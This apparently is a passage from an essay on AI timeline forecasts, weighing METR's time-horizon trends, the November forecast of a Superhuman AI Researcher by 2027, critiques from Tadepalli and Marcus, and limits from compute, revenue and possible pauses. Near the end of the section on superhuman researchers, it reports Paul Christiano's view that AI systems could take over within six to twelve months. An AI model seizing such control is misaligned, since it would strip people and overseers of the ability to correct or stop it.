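The dates moved again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, including all office work, before 2028. Such AI would meet the forecast's conditions on length and breadth, and probably on speed.

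Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI's help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, AI development reaches that speed-up five months later. They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
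| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent, since nearly all of them rely on data from one company.

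The last result also depends on taking the 1.7 as given. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three, the August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. If METR was ten times as likely to report a figure like this if it was true as if it was not, that chance should rise to at most about 29%, not to 100%. Lifland and colleagues do look for mistakes in the August model, but if it was wrong, its surviving runs are also a poor guide to February 2027.

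The record of *AI 2027* suggests another correction. If events move at 65% to 90% of the pace the group now expects, something it forecasts for the end of 2027 would still arrive very soon, between February and August 2028.

### Forecasters who expect it later

A forecaster can accept METR's trend for software and still expect AI to need decades before it can do every kind of office work, because slow progress in one occupation is enough to delay it. Suppose AI's horizon in some occupation has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes three years. At the 20 months per doubling that METR found for driving software, it takes nearly 17 years, until 2043. AI could therefore keep improving at all office work and still not be able to do every kind until the 2040s, if it improves at some kinds as slowly as it did at driving.

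Most past forecasts of AI progress were too slow, which is a reason to doubt such late dates. Todd compared what had happened by October 2026 with forecasts by AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they were earning $100 billion a year by July. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

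The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a proof for one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

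These mistakes concern software, mathematics and revenue, but most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so forecasters who were decades too late about mathematics may be much less wrong about when AI could manage a claims department.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, disputes the trend. When METR published its result for Mythos Preview, he objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate shows nothing about reliability and that the chart covers only software. He added that even a test of tasks lasting a day or two overstates the models' abilities, because a software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years. He is right about what the chart measures. His objections bear on how many more doublings AI needs,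 but they give no reason for the doublings to stop. According to Todd, in 2025 Marcus called a prediction of AI's success in mathematics pure fantasy.

### Does a superhuman researcher lead to everything else?

The most detailed reply to the November forecast is *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, by Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely agreed with METR's findings. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is evidence only about AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI research will become automated. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that is good at everything, because it would first need data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's report doesn't address whether it could.

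Zvi Mowshowitz makes the usual argument that a company with a superhuman AI researcher would use it to build better AI, and so would soon have AI that can do all office work. This is plausible where the researcher can generate its own practice tasks, as it can in programming. In insurance, the researcher might have to wait a year to learn whether a new way of settling claims led to fewer lawsuits. A better researcher would need fewer such results, but nobody knows how many fewer.

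Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, because METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In the economic model he uses, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, raising computing power for experiments to twice its usual level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI.

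He then works out what the staff's claims would imply. In Greenblatt's model, making everyone on a team twice as fast is worth about as much as having four times as many people, because some research has to be done one step at a time. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, they would be worth 49 times as many people without AI, so the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. OpenAI's researchers would give up only 40% of their team's headcount to keep AI, which in the same model means AI makes each of them about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

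Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. But if he is even roughly right, the November forecast loses its main support. He also notes that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with those of its competitors this autumn. That would be hard if the companies with the best internal AI were extending their lead, though he concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

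Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, none had arrived by the end of 2028. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

### Could the trend bend?

Every date in the first table assumes a constant doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR has seen no sign of the levelling off expected from an S-shaped curve. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, so the good fit doesn't show when growth will slow.

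One reason to expect faster growth is that longer jobs may require few new skills. Someone who can run a six-month project can probably run a twelve-month one, while going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may mean learning something new. Automating AI research would also speed up growth. If the first doubling took 110 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 1,100 days, so the time horizon would become infinite in about three years.

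Such an acceleration would bring the nearest date, for a one-month horizon on METR's tests, forward by only 12 days. It would bring the date for 80% success on OpenAI's tasks, which is more than nine doublings away, forward by over ten months, from July 2029 to September 2028. Forecasters who expect an acceleration therefore disagree most with other forecasters about real work and high reliability, for which there is the least evidence.

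Some of the growth of the last two years may also come from a gain that companies can make only once. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training computing on reinforcement learning. It can increase that fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing.

The early evidence for a large gain of this kind was weak. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's test at the time. He judged that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

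Growth may have slowed a little since then, though the apparent slowdown could easily come from a change in tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Faisal reports 110 days for November. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and in January new tasks alone had changed the estimate from 109 days to 89. If the old seven-month doubling time returned now, AI would reach a work month on METR's tests about seven months later than it otherwise would, and the most demanding row of the table more than two and a half years later.

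Money sets a firmer limit. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing tenfold each year. Three more years at that rate would take it from $65 billion in September 2026 to $65 trillion, about half of the world's annual output. Users' spending can't keep growing at its present pace either. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Another year at that monthly growth rate would bring the figure to nearly $800,000 a day.

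So revenue growth has to slow within a few years, and investors will eventually stop paying for computing that customers' spending doesn't cover. Kwa and colleagues expected slower growth in computing to slow the growth of the time horizon too, with better training methods making up part of the difference. The slowdown could matter a good deal for dates from 2029 on, but it matters little for a date in 2027, since companies have already bought or ordered much of the computing they will use by then.

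Companies or governments could also slow AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project's forecasters assume in their dates that nobody does, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for a slower pace, Infobae reports. A one-year pause in training stronger models would add more time to the nearest date in the table than all the remaining technical work does. Firms could still use the models they already have, and they could spend the year reorganising their work and finding cheaper ways to check what agents produce.
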